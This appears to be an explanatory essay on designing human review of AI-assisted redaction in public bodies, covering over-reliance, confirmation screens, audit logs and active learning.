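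Suppose officers behave in the same way, and a council's software misses something on 100 of its 1,000 forms. An officer who overlooks 16% of these misses lets 16 forms leak. The council then buys a much better tool, which misses something on only ten forms. The better tool makes the officer less attentive, so she now overlooks 30% of the misses, but the public is still much safer because only three forms leak.

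An officer could let more details leak with the software than without it. If she could match the clinicians and find 98.6% of details on her own, 1.4% would leak. Software with a recall of 96% leaves 4% of details for her to find. She has to catch at least 65% of these to match her unaided record, and they are likely to be the hardest to see, such as a faint signature on a bad scan. If she catches only 30%, 2.8% of details leak, twice as many as without the software.

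#### How far the laboratory results apply

Professionals at work, like volunteers in a laboratory, miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known cancers into a hospital's routine screening, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later reviewed the same cases in a session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

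Planning forms are easier to search in some ways. The signature usually sits in a labelled box, so an officer can check that box without scanning the whole page. She can also go back if she has doubts. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that much of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. This suggests that some of the misses in the original experiments were hasty responses rather than failures to see.

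A neighbour's objection letter could mention someone's illness in any paragraph, and unlike a form, it has no labelled boxes to show the officer where to look. The effect of rare errors is therefore likely to be worse on letters and emails than on standard forms. A council shouldn't use the percentages from baggage images in its risk assessment for either, since only a test on its own documents can provide those figures. But it would be unwise to assume that an officer will catch the same share of the software's misses after a year of nearly perfect suggestions as in the first week.

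### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms and government, argues that the usual policy response to these problems makes them worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world that call for human oversight. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments rely on human oversight to make risky or controversial algorithms acceptable.
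2. Oversight protects the public only if people can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. The evidence suggests that people generally can't do this well.
4. Requiring oversight therefore gives a false sense of security and legitimises flawed tools without fixing them.
5. It also lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame for harm to the staff who were supposed to prevent it.

The claim that governments use oversight as a justification fits redaction well. HHS presents human approval of every suggestion as a central safeguard of its pilot, and the natural defence of Homeland Security's "not high-impact" label is also that employees review the software's suggestions. Chen goes further, treating human review as non-negotiable.

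It is harder to dispute that oversight protects people only if it works. Confirmation does have other uses, though. For example, it gives the authority an officer who can give reasons for a redaction.

The weakest step in Green's argument, when applied to redaction, is the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that can't be checked at the time of the decision, such as a judge being told whether a defendant will commit another crime. An officer can look at the form and see whether the software has marked a phone number. People can correct wrong suggestions about details like this well if they have time to look. Green's claim is much stronger for items the software missed and for passages whose sensitivity depends on judgment. The reviewers who did no better than their imperfect tool are an example.

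Where oversight fails, it can legitimise a poor tool, because the promise of a check takes the place of evidence about the software. A supplier whose software misses 8% of signatures can tell the council that an officer checks everything, and the council can tell the public the same. Neither has much incentive to find out how many of the missed signatures the officer catches.

Officers may also be blamed unfairly for errors they miss. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who work with automated systems to the part of a car designed to absorb the impact of a crash, because they take the blame for failures they had little control over. A council remains legally liable for a leak, but it could still discipline an officer who missed the error. If managers gave her only a few seconds for each suggestion, blaming her would hide the fact that their time limit made the mistake likely.

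#### What follows for a council

Green wants institutions to take responsibility before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would have to justify using the tool at all and show evidence that any proposed human oversight would work. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. Green doesn't conclude that software should work without people.

Authorities can design better oversight, for example by changing the confirmation screen, and test whether it works. This reply to Green is close to what he asks for. The disagreement is mostly about timing, since he wants the evidence before the tool goes into use, while public bodies often promise to collect it during a pilot. A pilot is a reasonable place to gather evidence as long as officers still do a full review and the council has not already cut their reading time.

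*Evaluating the effects of machine pre-annotation and an interactive annotation interface* (South, Mowery and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial in which seven people marked identifying details in medical records. Each person reviewed 15 batches of 35 documents, with software assistance on seven randomly assigned batches and without it on the other eight. The researchers compared the results with a reference version they had made by resolving disagreements between the reviewers. A council could run a smaller trial like this on planning forms and add some documents with planted errors, because a reference version built from the reviewers' own marks can't include a detail that everyone missed.

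The other reply is that the software will miss the same signatures whether or not an officer reads the form, so an officer who catches only 30% of them still prevents some leaks. This is a good argument against dropping the check just because it is imperfect, but Green's worry that the council will treat the officer as a full safeguard remains. If the officer catches three missed signatures in ten, the council should buy and use the software on the understanding that the other seven will be published.

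## Designing the confirmation step

An officer who catches only three in ten missed signatures might catch more with a better screen and more time. Researchers have rarely tested confirmation screens for redaction, so the size of any improvement is hard to estimate. Malmqvist and Barber say that their interface still needs dedicated research. Most of the relevant experiments used other tasks, such as choosing food or reviewing drafts, and several sensible design choices are supported only by reasoning.

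### Reading before or after the suggestions

Software can show its suggestions as soon as the officer opens a document, or only after she has read it. Showing them immediately is faster, but she may then check the suggestions without reading the document.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, design features that make people think before they accept a suggestion, in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in three out of four questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered before seeing the suggestion, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

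| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The AI's mistakes were similar to redaction software missing a signature. Its list of recognised ingredients left out the one that mattered, and people who saw the list rarely noticed. However, the AI also recommended replacing a different ingredient, whereas redaction software that misses a signature does not suggest something else instead.

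The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. They made almost no difference to accuracy across all the questions, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right. The designs could still be worthwhile for a council, because an officer who wrongly doubts a correct suggestion loses a few seconds, while one who overlooks a signature the AI missed publishes it.

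The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that reading first is best. Reading first is still a better choice than a 30-second wait, because the officer spends the time on useful work. A busy officer would probably press a "show suggestions" button straight away.

If the reviewer had to mark every detail before seeing the software's suggestions, the council would lose most of the time savings it bought the software for. A reasonable compromise is to show her each page without marks and ask her to mark only what the software is likely to miss, such as signatures, handwriting and personal remarks in letters. She can leave typed phone numbers to the software. Nobody appears to have tested this version.

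### A list or highlights on the page

A list is quick to check and shows which words the software proposes to remove, but it leaves out their context. An officer who sees "Mill Farm, Mill Lane" in a list can't tell whether it is the applicant's home or the barn she wants to convert. Highlights on the page let the officer see that the address is in the box for the site.

Highlights draw attention to the marked words and away from the rest, so they don't solve the problem of missed items. They may not help much with wrong suggestions either. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay participants made more mistakes with a wrong AI suggestion than with no AI. This was true whether the suggestion came as a label, with written reasoning or with highlighted text, and highlighting had no notable effect on over-reliance.

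Highlights are therefore useful mainly because officers need context to judge an address. The page should fill most of the screen, with the list beside it as an index. The software should also take the officer through every page. A "next suggestion" button would skip pages with no suggestions, where a missed signature may be the only personal detail.

### How much one click should cover

Confirming each item separately gives the clearest record but quickly becomes tedious. If a phone number appears on six pages, confirming it six times protects the applicant no better than confirming it once. A single "accept all" button for the whole document is quick, but the officer can press it without looking at anything.

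Letting the officer confirm each group of identical items with one click is usually a good compromise, provided the items have the same role. If the applicant lives next to the barn, the same address could be her home on one page and the site on another. The screen should show each occurrence with a line of surrounding text and let the officer remove individual occurrences from the group.

Confirming items in groups suits details that people agree about. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to redact passages from documents such as emails, medical notes and government forms. It had classed some details as mandatory redactions, such as a car's number plate, and others as dependent on context, such as the car's make and model. Participants redacted 89.4% of the mandatory details but only 47.7% of the contextual ones. Some people redacted nearly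 all the contextual details and others almost none. A council should have officers confirm contextual items one at a time, and give them a written rule so that the result doesn't depend on which officer decides.

Extra clicks won't necessarily make officers think harder. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists an extra click at critical points as one possible remedy for over-reliance. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) shows that such measures can easily disappoint. In the experiment, 214 participants reviewed AI drafts and the plans behind them, some of which contained deliberate errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

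People who examined assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who answered "what if" questions. Neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions, and combining the two exercises didn't help. One analysis that adjusted for differences between participants linked the assumptions exercise to less accurate feedback. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a council shouldn't choose a screen only because officers like it.

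The officer would probably click through an "Are you sure?" box automatically too. If the council wants to slow her down, it should ask a question that she can answer only by looking at the page, such as "Which of these addresses is the site?" This suggestion is based on reasoning alone.

### Confidence scores and explanations

A well-calibrated low confidence score could prompt the officer to look again, but a high score could lead her to hurry. In the food experiment, participants who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure did no better than those who saw only an explanation. The earlier experiment with government documents found only weak signs that its random scores swayed reviewers.

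A council should hide confidence scores unless it has tested their calibration and found they help its officers. A specific warning, such as "this page is a poor scan", is more useful because officers then know what to look for.

Explanations are another common remedy for over-reliance, but according to the literature review in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), they don't reduce it on their own and can increase it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier finding that explanations made people trust right and wrong suggestions alike, while showing sources discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. For redaction, the source is the highlighted text on the page. A fluent explanation of why a memo counts as exempt advice could persuade an officer who would otherwise have disagreed, so the officer should record their own reason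 before reading it.

### Whether boxes start ticked

An officer who does nothing accepts the redactions if the boxes start ticked, but leaves the details in the published document if they start empty. A third option is to start with no choice selected and require her to choose before finishing.

The closest evidence again comes from Brynjólfsson and colleagues, who gave participants passages that already contained various partial or wrong redactions. Across 831 passages, those with better starting redactions tended to end up with better final ones, though the rank correlation was only 0.158, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers concluded that the starting marks influenced people, but some of the correlation could be because people had less work to do on passages that started out nearly right. The experiment used marks on text, so it didn't measure the effect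 of a ticked box.

In *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, two people marked identifying details in 2,100 pathology reports. Starting from marks made by software sped up the work with little difference in quality, though according to the paper, quality could suffer with a different tool.

For phone numbers and email addresses, the removal boxes should start ticked, because the officer may forget one and needlessly removing an office number is easier to fix than publishing a private one. Other addresses and policy advice need judgment, so they should start with no choice selected, because a default would favour one answer. The log should record untouched ticks separately, since they aren't confirmations.

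### Adding what the software missed

Adding a redaction should be as easy as accepting one. The officer should be able to select words directly on the page, or draw a box around items such as signatures, which are usually images. If she has to open another program or fill in a form, she has a reason not to look carefully for anything the software missed. Once she adds a name, the software can search the rest of the file for it and suggest redacting the other occurrences.

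*Transforming Redaction* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested software-assisted redaction with freelancers, who worked on three documents of 12 to 19 pages. One group used an AI tool and was told to look for missed items and redact them by hand. They correctly redacted 97.1% of the sensitive details in 15.75 minutes, compared with 91.4% in 19.1 minutes for people working manually. Another group used an older tool that left them to select some types of detail themselves. They correctly redacted 89.5%, and were not significantly more accurate or faster than people working manually.

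These results are encouraging, but the AI tool's supplier co-wrote the paper. The paper doesn't report what the tool found on its own, so it's unclear how much the freelancers added. The freelancers also earned more for finishing quickly and lost money for each missed or wrong redaction, incentives that council officers don't have.

The screen can also prompt the officer to check for details that a form should contain. If a form has a declaration on its last page and the software has found no signature there, the screen can show the question "Is page 12 signed?" to give the officer a reason to look at a place with no highlight. Checklists of this kind are used in medicine as a cognitive forcing function, but their use here is untested. They would suit standard forms much better than letters, because nobody can predict which paragraph of a letter will mention an illness.

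### The page as the public will see it

Before releasing the document, the officer should see every page with the redactions solid black and the highlights gone. A home address that she overlooked among six coloured marks may stand out once the marked text is blacked out. She can also notice over-redaction, because a site notice with no site address looks wrong. Brynjólfsson and colleagues gave participants an opaque preview but didn't measure its effect, so the case for this step also rests on reasoning.

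The preview should show the actual file that the council will publish. A simulation wouldn't reveal that the software had put a black box in the wrong place. Even the actual file can contain text that the officer can't see, so the automatic check for recoverable text is still needed.

The whole redaction flow would look like this:

| Screen | What the officer does | Support for the choice |
|---|---|---|
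| 1. Pages without marks | Reads every page and marks signatures, handwriting and personal remarks | Experiments on other tasks favour a forcing step, but not this one in particular |
| 2. Pages with highlights, no scores | Checks each suggestion in its context | Mostly reasoning, with weak evidence on scores |
| 3. Routine details, grouped and ticked | Confirms each group or removes an item from it | Reasoning, with weak evidence on starting marks |
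| 4. Addresses and other judgments, no default | Accepts, corrects or rejects each one | Evidence that people disagree about such details |
| 5. Expected details | Answers questions such as "Is page 12 signed?" | Reasoning alone |
| 6. Final file | Looks through every page, then releases it | Reasoning alone |

### A lighter flow for metadata

Putting an officer through six screens to record a drawing's scale would waste her time. The council can correct a wrong scale later, so one confirmation for the whole record is enough:

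1. The software fills in the fields and shows, beside each one, a small picture of the place where it found the value.
2. It flags blank fields and conflicts, such as a scale of 1:50 on one sheet and 1:100 on another.
3. The officer corrects any mistakes and saves the record with one click.
4. If someone reports an error after publication, an officer corrects the entry without reopening the redactions.

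Showing the small pictures applies the finding about sources, because the officer can compare "1:50" with the drawing without searching for the label. If the council auto-approves dates with high scores, she can skip them.

An officer should separately confirm any metadata that determines what people can see, such as a field that marks a document as "public" or a tag that hides an email from searches.

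### Time, training and authority

Officers need enough time to use the confirmation screen, however well it is designed. Malmqvist and Barber measured 35 seconds per document in their controlled test, which would leave an officer less than three seconds for each page of a 12-page file. Councils should set the time allowance by the number and type of pages, because a short objection letter may need more reading than a long set of drawings.

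Training should follow a written redaction standard, use the council's own documents and include details that the council's software has missed. Job experience helps, but not enough to rely on. In the experiment with tutors, the tutors got 66% of answers wrong when the AI gave a wrong label and nothing else, compared with about 76% for lay participants.

Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing designs tended to help people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who chose both the right ingredient and its best replacement rose from 2% to 11% with forcing designs. For the others, the rise from 3% to 6% wasn't statistically significant. A council should therefore test a new screen with ordinary staff as well as the enthusiasts who volunteer for pilots.

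The officer needs authority to reject a suggestion without asking a manager, and to delay a release if she has doubts. She also needs to know that a missed deadline won't count against her when she stops a file for a good reason.

Sensitive files, such as those that mention a child's health or someone hiding from a violent partner, should have a second reader. The second officer should start from an unmarked copy, because seeing the first officer's or the software's marks may lead her to overlook the same things. The council can then compare the two sets of redactions. A second reading roughly doubles the work, so it makes sense only for a small share of files. The council should choose these by subject and let any officer refer others, because a file with a missed detail can still have high scores.

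Managers shouldn't set targets for acceptance rates or speed, because an officer can raise her acceptance rate by approving wrong suggestions and work faster by not reading. The freelancers in the experiment by Peng and colleagues had a financial reason to hurry, but they also paid for each mistake. A council that rewards speed and never finds out about most missed signatures gives its officers only the incentive to hurry.

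### What the log should record

Chen identifies poor record-keeping as a barrier to using AI for redaction. A useful log has one entry for each suggestion, as in this invented example:

| Entry | Example | What the council can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Address, page 1, with its position | What the software proposed to remove |
| Score | 0.91 | Whether scores are well calibrated, even if officers don't see them |
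| Action | Rejected | Whether the officer accepted, corrected or rejected it, or left a default alone |
| Time | Shown 10:14:05, rejected 10:14:12 | Whether she had a realistic chance to check it |
| Officer | Officer 27 | Who can explain the decision |
| Model version | Model, prompt and filtering rules in use that day | Whether errors began after an update |
| Final file | Hash of the published PDF | Which version the public received |

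A detail that the officer adds also needs an entry, with the suggestion and score left blank. These entries are valuable because they record what the software missed. They don't record what both the software and the officer missed, so a short list of additions could mean that the software works well or that the officer read carelessly.

The log can become a privacy risk if it contains every phone number the council removed. It should normally store a detail's type and position instead of its text, and only a few staff should have access to the log. The recorded times also need careful interpretation, because seven seconds may be enough to check a phone number, and a ten-minute gap may mean that the officer answered the telephone.

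### One application through two designs

Suppose the barn application runs to 12 pages and the software makes nine suggestions. Eight are right: the applicant's phone number in three places, her email address in two and her home address in three. The ninth is the barn's address on page 1, which should stay. The software has also missed a faint signature on page 12. (The times and catch rates in this example are invented.)

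In the weak design, the officer sees a list of nine ticked items with their confidence scores and an "accept all" button. The barn's address has a score of 0.91 and looks like the other addresses. She glances down the list, accepts everything and finishes in 20 seconds. As a result, the council publishes the signature and blacks out the address that neighbours need. The log records nine acceptances out of nine, so a manager who looks only at speed and acceptance would think the system was working well.

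In the better design, the officer first spends three minutes reading the 12 pages without marks. She sees the signature and draws a box over it. The software then shows its nine suggestions in four groups. She confirms the phone number and email groups and accepts the home address. She rejects the barn's address because the highlight is in the box for the site. These decisions and the question about page 12 take 30 seconds. She then looks through the final file for 50 seconds, for a total of four minutes and 20 seconds.

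The officer could still overlook the signature, so the value of the extra four minutes per application depends on how often the better design makes a difference. Howard missed 8% of signatures in its tests. At that rate, it would miss about 80 in 1,000 applications with one signature each. Suppose officers catch 10% of these with the weak design and 70% with the better one. The council would publish 24 signatures instead of 72. At £20 an hour, the extra time would cost about £1,330, or £28 for each signature protected. It would also prevent some other leaks and needless redactions.

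If the better design raised the catch rate only from 10% to 20%, it would protect eight signatures, at about £170 each. The council could find out which figure is closer by planting errors in test documents before it commits to the longer review.

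## Using active learning to direct officers' attention

A council may be able to give only some of its applications the longer review. Active learning, in which the software picks the cases a person should label next, is one way to choose them.

Researchers developed active learning to reduce the amount of labelling people must do. A label is a person's answer about one case, such as "remove this" or "this letter is sensitive". The central idea, according to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010), is that a model can reach greater accuracy with fewer labels if it can choose the data it learns from. An archive with millions of unread emails and few reviewers needs such a method. A council using Howard needs it less, because its officers already label every suggestion when they confirm or reject it.

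### One round of the loop

Suppose a council has 5,000 old letters from neighbours and wants a model that flags the ones mentioning someone's health. One round goes like this:

1. **Score.** The model gives each unread letter a probability that it mentions health.
2. **Select.** The software ranks the letters and picks a batch, such as the 20 with probabilities nearest to 0.5.
3. **Label.** An officer reads those 20 letters and marks each one "yes" or "no".
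4. **Update.** The software adds her answers to the training data and retrains the model.
5. **Repeat.** The new model scores the remaining 4,980 letters, and the software picks another 20.

Retraining is essential to active learning. IEEE's *Active learning* says it makes the method a repeated procedure instead of a single choice of data at the start. If nobody retrains the model on the officer's answers, the council only has a queue with the doubtful letters at the front. That may still be useful, and it may be all that Howard's developers mean when they promise additional review for uncertain cases.

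Batch size also matters. McDonald tried batches of up to 100 government documents. Batches of 50 or 100 worked best for the first hundred documents, when the model was almost untrained, but batches of 20 produced the best classifier with the least reading overall.

### Measuring uncertainty

Uncertainty sampling, the most common form of active learning, sends people the cases the model is least sure of. *Active Learning* (2014), a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, gives three ways to measure this uncertainty. In these measures, P is the probability the model assigns to a label.

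- Least confidence = 1 − P(most likely label). The software picks the highest value.
- Margin = P(most likely label) − P(second most likely label). The software picks the lowest value.
- Entropy = −Σ P(label) × log₂ P(label), summed over all the labels. The software picks the highest value.

Entropy measures how much information the answer would supply on average. For a yes-or-no question it is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, as for a coin toss, and about 0.19 bits at 0.97, where the answer would rarely be a surprise. The details on the barn application come out like this:

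| Detail on the form | Confidence score | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference number | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Barn's address | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Home address | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| Phone number | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Signature | none | – | – | – |

All three measures rank the details in the same order. This is always true for a yes-or-no question, because each measure depends only on how far the score is from 0.5.

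Margin, least confidence and entropy can disagree when there are more than two labels. Suppose the model gives one drawing a probability of 0.50 of being a floor plan, 0.49 of being a site plan and 0.01 of being an elevation. For another drawing, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Margin selects the first drawing, because the gap between its top two labels is only 0.01, compared with 0.10 for the second. Least confidence and entropy select the second, because its top probability is lower and its probabilities are more evenly spread. Margin suits a council that wants to stop its software confusing floor plans with site plans.

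### Searching for rare documents

Lawyers use a different kind of active learning. In American lawsuits, each side must search its files for documents relevant to the case, often a few thousand among hundreds of thousands. Continuous active learning sends the reviewer the documents most likely to be relevant, retrains the model on her answers, and repeats this until relevant documents become scarce.

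Cormack and Grossman, in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, compared this with uncertainty sampling and with training on random documents. They simulated eight searches, four of them from real legal matters, in collections where 0.25% to 3.92% of documents were relevant. With the other two methods, people label documents to train a model, then stop training and read the documents it ranks highest. The table shows roughly how many documents people would have to read, including those labeled for training, to find 75% of the relevant ones in three of the searches.

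| Search | Likeliest first | Uncertainty sampling, ideal stopping point | Uncertainty sampling, stopped at 2,000 | Random training, ideal stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about fantasy football | 11,000 | 13,000 | 55,000 | 35,000 |
| A regulator's request (matter A) | 11,000 | 12,000 | 210,000 | 85,000 |
| A regulator's request (matter D) | 18,000 | 18,000 | 60,000 | 37,000 |

Uncertainty sampling did almost as well as continuous active learning when training stopped at the ideal moment, but a lawyer can only identify that moment afterwards. In matter A, stopping too early would have meant reading nearly 20 times as many documents.

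Cormack and Grossman attribute the difference to the methods' aims. Uncertainty sampling is meant to build the best classifier, so people spend their time on marginal documents. The aim of continuous active learning is to find relevant documents, and it uses each classifier only to pick the next batch.

In an early comparison, Lewis and Gale found that uncertainty sampling generally works better when relevant documents are common, while picking the documents most likely to be relevant works well when relevant ones are rare (cited in Cormack and Grossman, 2015, *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*).

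Active learning is also hard to start when relevant documents are rare. In one of the simulated searches, a starting set of 1,000 random documents contained only two relevant ones, and the reviewer would have had to read 637,000 documents to find 75% of the relevant ones. Starting from a keyword search cut that to 6,000. The 2015 version of the method needs only one relevant document, or one made up from the request. A council looking for letters about health could start with one that an officer remembers.

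#### Why a release can't stop at 75%

Continuous active learning doesn't show which pages an officer can leave unread before a public body releases documents. In a lawsuit, the search can end when finding more documents would cost more than they are worth. A public body can't apply that rule to protected details, because it will disclose any it misses.

It is better suited to cleaning up after a mistake. Suppose a council discovers an unredacted signature on a form it published last year. An officer could give the software that form as an example, check the most similar pages first and take down any others with unredacted signatures. With 50,000 forms online, this would remove many of the leaks much sooner than checking the forms in date order.

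There may be more leaks after the last one she finds. Cormack and Grossman recount a study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched by keyword until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found about 20%.

Active learning can also lose its advantage over time. Chhatwal, Huber-Fliflet and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Evaluations of Active Learning Strategies in Legal Document Review*, found that the strategy lawyers commonly use identified informative documents quickly in real legal data but became less effective as the review went on.

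### Learning from the words reviewers redact

The closest test to public-sector redaction is in *Active Learning Strategies for Technology Assisted Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2018). It used 3,801 government documents that government reviewers had already checked for personal information and for material that could damage international relations. About 13% were sensitive.

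No one reviewed anything new for the experiment. The software picked 20 documents at a time from a set of about 2,500, looked up the earlier reviewers' decisions, retrained a simple word-based classifier and tested it on 500 other documents. The researchers repeated this with 25 different samples. McDonald's later account gives results for four ways of picking the documents:

| Documents the software picked first | Documents reviewed before the classifier found 30% of the sensitive ones |
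|---|---|
| Smallest margin | 240 |
| Largest expected gain from correcting an error | 380 |
| Most likely to be sensitive | 980 |
| Highest entropy | 1,240 |

The gap between margin and entropy is odd because the classifier had only two labels, "sensitive" and "not sensitive", so both formulas should have ranked the documents in the same order. The difference must come from the implementation, perhaps from scores that didn't add up to one, but neither account discusses it. Margin's lead over the other methods may be real, but a council shouldn't conclude that margin beats entropy for yes-or-no decisions.

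The experiment also didn't include random selection, so it can't show how much reading active learning saves over picking documents out of a hat.

#### Marking the sensitive text

The more useful result concerns the text that reviewers mark within each document. A label of "sensitive" on a ten-page report doesn't identify the sentence that caused it, so McDonald and colleagues also used the reviewers' marks on the sensitive text itself. The classifier gave much more weight to words that appeared in those marks and also helped to separate sensitive documents from harmless ones.

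The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sensitive documents the classifier identifies and the share of harmless ones it clears. Guessing scores 0.5. With margin sampling alone, the classifier reached about 0.7 after 1,700 documents. With the marked text, it reached the same score after 820, which is 51% fewer. After 500 documents, it found 61% of the sensitive documents with the marks and 41% without them.

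Marking the text costs a public body almost nothing, because the officer has to mark it anyway to redact it.

The saving came early, though, and performance fell noticeably after peaking at 820 documents. Averaged over the whole simulated review, balanced accuracy was almost the same with the marks (0.650) as without them (0.648). A body with a few hundred documents from an unfamiliar collection could gain a lot from the method, but one that intends to review all 2,500 would gain little. A balanced accuracy of 0.7 is also far too low for releasing documents unread.

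### What can improve when the model is rented

McDonald and colleagues could retrain their classifier in every round because they owned it. Howard rents its models through an API, a connection to the provider's computers. The council can't change the model on the other end, so "learning" has to mean changing something else. There are at least five possibilities:

| What changes | Example | Personal details it requires |
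|---|---|---|
| A rule | If an address matches the site recorded for the application, suggest keeping it | None |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Two forms that show which address stayed and which one went | Those on the forms, unless the council invents them |
| Recalibrated scores | Suggestions with scores near 0.9 were right 80% of the time, so treat 0.9 as 0.8 | None, only scores and outcomes |
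| A small local classifier | A model on the council's own computers flags pages that may contain a signature | Those on the training pages |
| Fine-tuning | The provider trains a separate copy of its model on thousands of past forms | Those on the training forms |

A rule is often the best first fix for a repeated mistake. If officers keep rejecting the software's suggestions to remove site addresses, one rule can prevent hundreds of similar mistakes, and anyone can read it to see why the software behaves as it does. Rules can't help much when a letter hints at an illness, and worked examples are more promising for those cases.

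Experiments in other fields suggest that examples in a prompt can partly replace retraining. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review of research on materials, describes a system by Wang and colleagues in which a language model suggests which material to test next. The software adds each result to the prompt without changing the model. On four sets of materials, the system usually found the best candidate after testing less than 30% of the set. That figure doesn't transfer to finding every phone number, which is a very different task from finding one best material, but adding results to the prompt would work with a rented model.

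Active learning is useful even where officers confirm every suggestion, because a prompt can hold only a limited number of examples. A council with 10,000 confirmed suggestions might have room for ten, and it should choose cases that the model gets wrong when they are not in the prompt.

Language models can also select cases for labelling, write new ones and supply the labels, as the survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025) describes. Writing new cases looks particularly useful for redaction, because an invented planning form contains no real person's phone number. Having a model supply the labels is riskier, because a model that misses faint signatures on forms will also miss them when it labels the training data.

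Recent evidence is mixed on whether careful selection is worth the effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested it in preference training, which teaches a model which answers people prefer. Active selection gave little or no benefit over choosing examples at random, apparently in part because modern models have already learned so much before this training starts. The experiment used one selection strategy, two datasets and fairly small models, so it doesn't settle the question for redaction. But it is a good reason to run a comparison with random selection before paying for a more elaborate method.

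Officers' labels can also help a council choose which model to rent. Howard can switch between providers, but testing each model on thousands of forms would take a lot of officers' time. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) presents a method that picks the few cases most likely to show which model is best, and tests it on 23 datasets and 156 models. Providers often replace their models, and a council could use a similar method each time.

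Because rules and recalibrated scores are cheap, easy to reverse and usable without storing personal details, most councils should begin with them and leave fine-tuning until last.

### The cost of keeping confirmed details

The confirmed details most useful for training are also the ones a council should be most reluctant to keep. If each of the pilot councils' 17,500 yearly applications contains five details to remove, a full training file would gain about 87,500 entries a year. These would be phone numbers, home addresses and signatures, each labelled by type, so a thief could use the file more easily than the original forms.

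Data protection law requires a council to have a specific purpose for holding personal data, to hold only what that purpose requires and to delete it when it is no longer needed. The barn applicant gave her phone number so that the council could deal with her application. Improving a supplier's software is a different purpose, which the council has to justify separately and explain to her. That purpose would be harder to justify if a rule or an invented example would improve the software just as much.

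Active learning may make the file more sensitive. Routine phone numbers have high scores, so the software rarely selects them. It is more likely to select unusual cases, such as a handwritten note about a child's illness.

A council can reduce the risk by storing only the type and position of each confirmed detail, as it might in an audit log. When the supplier needs training data, the software can look up the details in the original files, so deleting those files also removes the training data. The software can also replace names and phone numbers with invented ones of the same form. Malmqvist and Barber plan to publish a de-identified version of their 440 test documents, which would let other developers test software without access to the originals.

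Fine-tuning is harder to undo. A model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, and deleting an applicant's form from the training file doesn't remove its influence on the model. If the applicant's erasure request succeeds, the council may have to ask the provider to retrain the model without the form.

### How active learning differs from auto-approval

Auto-approval determines who makes the final decision on a suggestion. Active learning determines which cases people spend their labelling time on. A public body can adopt either one, both or neither:

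| | Software doesn't choose what people label | Software chooses what people label |
|---|---|---|
| An officer confirms every suggestion | Ordinary confirmation | Howard, as its developers describe it |
| Confident suggestions take effect alone | Auto-approval with a fixed model | Auto-approval with a model that keeps learning |

The State Department's cable review is close to the last of these, since it accepted confident predictions and retrained its model on reviewers' decisions.

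People confuse auto-approval with active learning because both use confidence scores and send doubtful cases to a person. In a demonstration, they may look identical. But auto-approval removes the phone number with a score of 0.99 from the form without an officer's involvement, while under active learning alone the number waits for her review like everything else.

#### Where officers confirm everything

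If officers confirm every suggestion on 1,000 forms with ten suggestions each, they make 10,000 confirmations. Active learning doesn't reduce that number. A supplier that promises savings from active learning should explain whether it really means auto-approval.

Active learning can still change the order of the work. An officer could check the doubtful addresses in the morning, when she is fresh, and the obvious phone numbers later. The drawback is that the later suggestions will contain few errors, so she may stop looking for them.

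A more valuable use of the scores is to trigger a second look, for example by sending a form to another officer if any suggestion on it has a score between 0.4 and 0.8. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) proposes that the software should select the labeller as well as the case, because people with different backgrounds may label the same text differently. A council could, for example, send a letter about domestic violence to an officer with safeguarding training.

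The remaining benefit, better suggestions in future, is fairly small. In Howard's tests, users accepted 92% of suggestions. If learning halved the 8% they didn't accept, officers would make 400 fewer corrections per 10,000 suggestions, saving just over an hour at ten seconds per correction. The council would gain more if the software learned to find details it had been missing.

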